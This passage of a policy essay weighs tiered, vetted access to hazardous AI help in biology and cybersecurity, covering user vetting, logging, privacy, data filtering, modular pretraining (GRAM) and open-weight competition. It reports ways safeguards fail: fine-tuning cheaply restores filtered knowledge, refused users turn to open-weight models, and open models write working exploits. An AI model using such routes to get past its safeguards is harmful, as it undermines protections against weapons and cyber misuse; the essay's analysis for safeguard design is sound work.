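Project limits can also get in the way of good science, because a researcher who gets a surprising result may need to ask about something that wasn't in the application. If every change takes two weeks to approve, some scientists will avoid the delay by writing very broad applications, and the limits will then restrict little. A company could accept small changes immediately and reserve review for requests that move into more dangerous work.

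### Logging and later review

Teixeira's colleagues noticed his interest in intelligence several times. Someone saw him reading intelligence in the summer of 2022. In September he copied something onto a note and was told to shred it, but nobody checked whether he did. In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that leaders wondered where he had got his information. In January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence again.

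Supervisors told him to stop and wrote memos, but did not give the memos to security officials, partly because some feared the officials would "overreact". Nobody monitored what he printed. The FBI thinks he began posting secrets in February 2022, and arrested him in April 2023. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General found that proper reports could have shortened the leak by several months. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

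An AI company can keep a much better record than Teixeira's supervisors did, but someone still has to act on it. Suppose the company in the earlier example has accepted about 95,000 users, two of them malicious, and its monitoring flags 1% of users each year. Reviewers would examine about 950 people a year, which is manageable for a large company, and find at most two attackers. Attackers whose questions fit their approved projects are a harder problem, because reviewers would have no obvious reason to stop them.

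Review can stop an attacker who needs months of help, but it comes too late if one answer is enough to do the damage. It may also deter people who know that investigators could identify them.

### Making institutions answer for their users

The threat of losing access for everyone gives a university a good reason to vet its staff carefully. But after something has gone wrong, it also gives the university a reason to withhold information, as Teixeira's unit did with much less at stake.

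A company could discourage institutions from concealing misuse by punishing concealment more severely than the misuse itself. An institution that promptly reported a suspicious user would keep its access, much as nuclear rules protect people who make honest mistakes when classifying information. The US programme for handling dangerous pathogens, which Feldman and colleagues describe, is another useful model because it divides the work. The government checks individuals against security records, and laboratories control their day-to-day access.

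Shared responsibility would probably make institutions more cautious about outsiders. A university gains little by sponsoring an independent researcher and could lose a tool that thousands of its staff use. If companies also made institutions pay for any harm, compliance departments might refuse all but the safest applicants. A laboratory that was secretly part of a weapons programme would be less worried, since its government could set up another laboratory.

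### The cost to privacy

All these replies require companies or institutions to know more about honest users. A scientist's questions can reveal an unpublished discovery or a plan that would interest a competitor. Anthropic learned about the toxin research partly from progress reports that Claude had helped write. The company thinks such information could warn governments about dangerous research and, in extreme cases, support police action. But if a vaccine researcher's work triggers a false alarm, the same investigators may read that researcher's confidential grant application.

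Detecting slow misuse also requires keeping records for a long time. Anthropic normally deletes its records of Fable and Mythos use after 30 days, so those records alone would not reveal a pattern that took a year to develop. Keeping every conversation for longer would expose more user data to theft and court demands. A company could instead delete the text and keep a short note that a filter had flagged a request in a certain category. Reviewers would lose some of the context they need to clear an innocent user, but the company would hold much less data on most users.

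Deeper background checks involve more personal questions. Fuchs's case seems to support asking about politics, but Oppenheimer's shows how unfairly officials can use the answers. Ivins's case could support checking psychiatric records, but scientists who feared losing access might then avoid treatment. An AI company is badly placed to judge political or psychiatric evidence. The National Research Council warned that unreliable screening can drive away skilled people and infringe civil liberties for too little benefit, and screening for AI access could have the same effects.

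Intrusive checks are easier to justify when they apply to few people. In the moderate example, 95,000 people would give up some privacy so that reviewers could look for two attackers. If the company answered ordinary laboratory questions for everyone and reserved its closest monitoring for 2,000 scientists who needed the most sensitive help, the same 1% flag rate would produce about 20 reviews a year. A reviewer could then examine each case carefully and phone the scientist before suspending their access.

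## Whether a tier can be enforced when open models exist

After deciding whom to trust, a company still has to keep restricted help from everyone else. It can use safety filters on its own servers or train models that lack the hazardous knowledge. But it cannot control open-weight models, which anyone can download, or what approved users do with the answers.

### Giving users different capabilities

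The easiest method is to run one model with different filters for each tier, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Adding a tier then requires only new filter settings. But the restricted knowledge remains in the model that serves the public, so anyone who gets past the filters or steals the model can reach it. SecureBio tested one unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no biological safeguards, although the underlying model was the same.

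A company can instead train a separate model for the public and leave the sensitive material out of its training data. This is called data filtering, and it happens before training, whereas a safety filter checks requests and answers. Training separate models is expensive because each set of abilities needs its own training run. A company can reduce the cost by training one general model and then further training each copy on a single field, but it still has to run several models, some of which few people will use.

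Filtering training data can also leave much of a model's hazardous capability intact. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. This cut the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by only a third, though useful abilities survived. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They found that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, and that filtering became more effective as models grew.

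The newest method builds the sensitive knowledge into parts of a single model that the company can remove.

| Method | Main cost | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Change the filters on a shared model | Maintaining the filters | The public's model still contains the knowledge |
| Train separate models | Extra training and servers for each set of abilities | Related material can still teach the model some of what the company left out |
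| Build in removable parts | Labelled data and a more complicated training run | Overlapping fields are hard to separate, and nobody has shown that it works in the largest models |

### Modular pretraining

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests Wybitul's idea of putting each field's knowledge in a module that runs only for authorised users. Most of the team worked at the company AE Studio, and two members worked at Anthropic, which helped provide computing power.

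A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a large block of parameters that does much of the processing. The method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive field. The block's output becomes

output = core(x) + m₁ × virology(x) + m₂ × cybersecurity(x) + …

Here x is the input, and each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The difficulty is to make the virology knowledge collect in the virology module, which GRAM does during training:

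1. The developers label the training text as general or as belonging to one of the sensitive fields.
2. When the model trains on general text, the core learns from it. In the main experiment, a randomly chosen module also ran and learned about a fifth of the time, so that the core would work well with or without the modules.
3. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only about half the time. The other modules stay off and learn nothing.
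4. After training, the company switches on the modules that a particular user may have and removes the others.

Letting the core learn from more of the virology text would make the model better at virology, but the core would then keep more of that knowledge after the company removed the module. With four modules, one training run produces 16 combinations, each of which would need its own run under data filtering.

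#### What the tests found

Roland and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in each field. Their score, the compute ratio, is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the text equally well. A model that scores 0.6 in a field predicts that field's text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

A test of GRAM used two million synthetic children's stories and treated four of their 48 topics as restricted. With only the module for stories about alien encounters switched on, the model scored 0.99 on that topic and 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A separate model trained without the deadline stories scored 0.99 and 0.65 on the same two topics, so GRAM did about as well as data filtering.

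A more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The restricted fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again came close to data filtering in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it removed. Producing five models took five times as much computing power with filtering as with GRAM.

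They then trained each model briefly on text from the fields it was supposed to lack. This training reversed most of the effect of an "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did, probably because most of the restricted knowledge had never entered the core.

Adapters, which are small add-ons trained after the main model, also did well one at a time. But running several together made the model worse, while GRAM's modules combined without this loss. The difference would matter if a company approved a user for both virology and cybersecurity.

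GRAM did best when the labels were incomplete. With only half the training text labelled, it scored 0.60 on the restricted fields, where lower is better, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. No company can label everything on the web correctly, so tolerance for incomplete labels may be GRAM's most useful advantage.

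The experiments also covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones in the restricted fields but stayed close to them elsewhere, and GRAM followed the same pattern. The evidence is weaker for models of 2 billion parameters or more, because each was trained only once.

#### Limits of the result

A model with a compute ratio of 0.60 may still know a good deal about virology, just as an ordinary model may when it is 60% of the way through its training. The tests measured how well models predict text, which is related to, but not the same as, how much they could help someone in a laboratory.

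The attempts to restore the missing knowledge were also modest. The earlier study *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that filtered language models resisted further training on about 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues expect a more determined effort to partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

Researchers don't know whether a model's restricted knowledge stays separate from the rest after the further training that turns the model into a chatbot, or whether existing results hold for the largest commercial models. Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate, because a field that a company wants to restrict can overlap heavily with one it wants to keep.

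The tested modules also pose a problem for tiered access because they cover whole fields. If a company removed the virology module from its public model, a student asking about measles would get a worse answer, and an approved virologist would get the most dangerous topics along with the routine ones. The company would need narrower modules, perhaps one for the highest-risk set in *BioTIER*. In the story experiment, GRAM still separated topics when the number of restricted ones rose from four to 20, but children's stories are probably easier to sort than virology papers.

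### Filtering open-weight protein models

A developer could also filter sensitive knowledge out of an open-weight model's training data. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers have sometimes cited data filtering to justify releasing a model openly. But people who download a model can train it further, so filtering works only if the missing knowledge is hard to put back.

AISI staff and outside researchers tested this with specialised biological models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of the popular ESM-2 family. They trained some on all the available proteins and others on data without certain viral proteins. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect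 humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

The models then had to fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and work out which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other. Filtering mostly affected performance on viral proteins. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, those trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins.

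One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, though, and predictions for some other families hardly changed. Broader filters also had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many proteins increased the loss on viral proteins by only about 60%.

Further training on the withheld proteins restored almost all of the missing abilities in filtered models of every size. Even the most expensive recovery would cost less than $80 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. That figure doesn't include the work of finding suitable data, but most protein data is public.

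Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with the right data could also reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Such filtering is much harder to undo than a trained refusal, but it mainly stops people who lack the data or the skill to train a model. The protein study did not test whether any of its models could help someone cause harm.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their results give some support to controlling data, because the models became good at a family of viruses mainly by training on that family. The Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed depend on this link between training data and ability.

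#### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Keeping a biological tool private may not be enough either, because AI models can now rebuild some tools from published descriptions. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked four AI models to recreate three biological tools. Each model worked without internet access and received training data, 12 hours on one graphics chip, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool.

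One of the tools was a molecular design program whose owner has never released the code. All four models roughly matched its published score, at an average cost of about $13 per attempt. The best model also matched ProteinMPNN, a well-known protein design program, but none clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three.

The models copied single functions rather than whole tools. The score for the private program measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, and a valid molecule can still be useless. The models also started with suitable training data, which a real imitator would have to find. Claude Fable 5 refused to take part, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did the work.

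### Asking an open-weight model instead

Critics of tiered access to hazardous knowledge can argue that an attacker refused by a gated model can ask an open-weight one instead, while honest scientists still have to apply for access.

A user whose question is refused by one model can easily switch to an open-weight model. In a September 2026 comparison by bede.im, four open-weight models answered a molecular biology question that Opus 5.5 had refused. The researchers reached the four models through an online service, so they didn't need powerful computers of their own. The cheapest answer cost four cents, and the whole comparison cost $4.59.

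The comparison used only one prompt and one expert grader, and the same DeepSeek model scored 85% on one setting and 60% on another, a difference as large as any between the models. The question also concerned an ordinary laboratory method, so the result doesn't show how well open-weight models would answer a dangerous question. They would often try to answer one, though, since the best of them refused fewer than half of the risky prompts in the *BioTIER* tests.

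Cybersecurity offers more direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises the research group's October report that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for Firefox flaws before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. Anthropic reserves this kind of help for its higher cybersecurity tiers.

Governments have concentrated on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary US framework covers cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but apparently does not yet cover open models. Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them too. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself during a security breach.

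#### How far behind are they?

Open-weight models are still behind the best closed ones, but how far behind depends on the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index. Barry, writing for Epoch AI, made a similar comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short security tasks and longer simulated attacks on computer networks.

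| Source | Ability | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Four months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Six to seven months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best model, 177 days for the best American one |

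Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The AISI simulations had no defenders, so the models might do worse against a real, well-protected network. AISI warned that its results could not show how soon open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

None of these figures is for biology. The lag there could be longer or shorter than on a general index, which combines many unrelated skills.

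### What a delay is worth

Supporters of tiered access can accept that open-weight models will catch up and still think the delay is useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders have the best models and most attackers don't. The flaws that Mozilla fixed with Mythos Preview, for example, will stay fixed after open-weight models can find them.

In biology, a delay of a few months would still postpone some attacks, but defenders could do much less with the time because defences take longer to build.

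Refusals may also reduce harm by making attackers work harder. This argument is weak when the attacker wants one answer, which the bede.im researchers could get for a few cents, but stronger when the attacker needs reliable help over many weeks. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND examined the conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial in which AI gave novices little advantage. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice and that a 2026 model corrected some of those mistakes. An attacker forced to use an older or weaker model might fail more often, but this protection will shrink as open-weight models become more reliable.

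#### How open models change the calculation

Every new open-weight model gives attackers another source of help, which reduces the uplift from a gated model. In the earlier virology example, the expected harm per attacker (H) was $10 million. Suppose an open-weight model already adds 80% of that harm and every refused attacker would use it. The gated model then adds the remaining 20%, so H falls to $2 million.

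If one in 100 people asking is malicious, as before, the average harm from answering everyone falls from $100,000 to $20,000. The average benefit is still $19,800, so the company would almost break even without vetting.

But if half of the refused attackers would never try the open-weight model, refusing each of them prevents the full $10 million of expected harm. The average H is then $6 million, and the average harm from answering everyone rises to $60,000. Whether the company should still restrict the help depends on how many attackers would give up, which nobody knows.

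#### Measuring the benefit

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far existing biosecurity tests fall short of estimating actual danger. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed models have the same weakness, because they track when a model reached a score rather than when attackers could do more with it.

A better test would randomly divide novices into four groups and give them all the same harmless laboratory task. One group would have only the internet. The other three would have the internet and one AI model each, either the best open-weight model, a company's public model or the company's version for verified users. If the group with the verified version did much better than the one with the open-weight model, the tier would still be withholding something useful to an attacker. Researchers could repeat the trial after each major open-weight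 release to see how long the difference lasted.

A trial with volunteers can't show whether a real attacker would give up after a refusal. To learn that, investigators would have to record which models attackers had tried, in what order, and whether a refusal had delayed them. In cybersecurity, researchers could also compare the date when a closed model first gained an ability with the date of the first known attack that used it, and count the flaws that defenders fixed in between. This could give a reasonable estimate because attacks on software are common. Biological attacks are so rare that researchers would have to rely mostly on trials.

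### Answers that approved users pass on

Even if no open-weight model could match a restricted tier, the tier's answers could still reach people outside it. Suppose one of Ruth's students gets help with an exploit under the laboratory's Red Team Access and emails it to a friend at another university. Anthropic vetted the student's team but knows nothing about the friend, and closing the laboratory's account would not get the exploit back.

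A friend who is sent an answer from a restricted tier might not know that it was restricted. Text from an AI model has no markings to show this, so an answer written for a verified virologist looks like any other once someone has pasted it into an email. A classified nuclear document, by contrast, is marked, and a derivative classifier has to mark any new report that repeats the secret.

An AI company could label an answer with its tier and the people who may read it. The label would help honest users avoid mistakes, but anyone could delete it. It would also have little legal force over the friend, who never agreed to the company's terms. If the student explained the exploit in different words, someone would have to decide whether the label still applied. The Energy Department has thousands of officials trained to make such decisions, while an access programme would probably leave them to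 the student.

Scientists also pass on knowledge as part of their job. A vaccine researcher who uses a restricted model will want to publish the methods that worked, and the developers of the next open-weight model may train it on the paper. The company that provides the restricted model could ask to review papers before publication, but many universities would refuse to let a supplier decide what their scientists may publish. The company could more easily refuse to give even verified users the few answers that would be too dangerous to publish.
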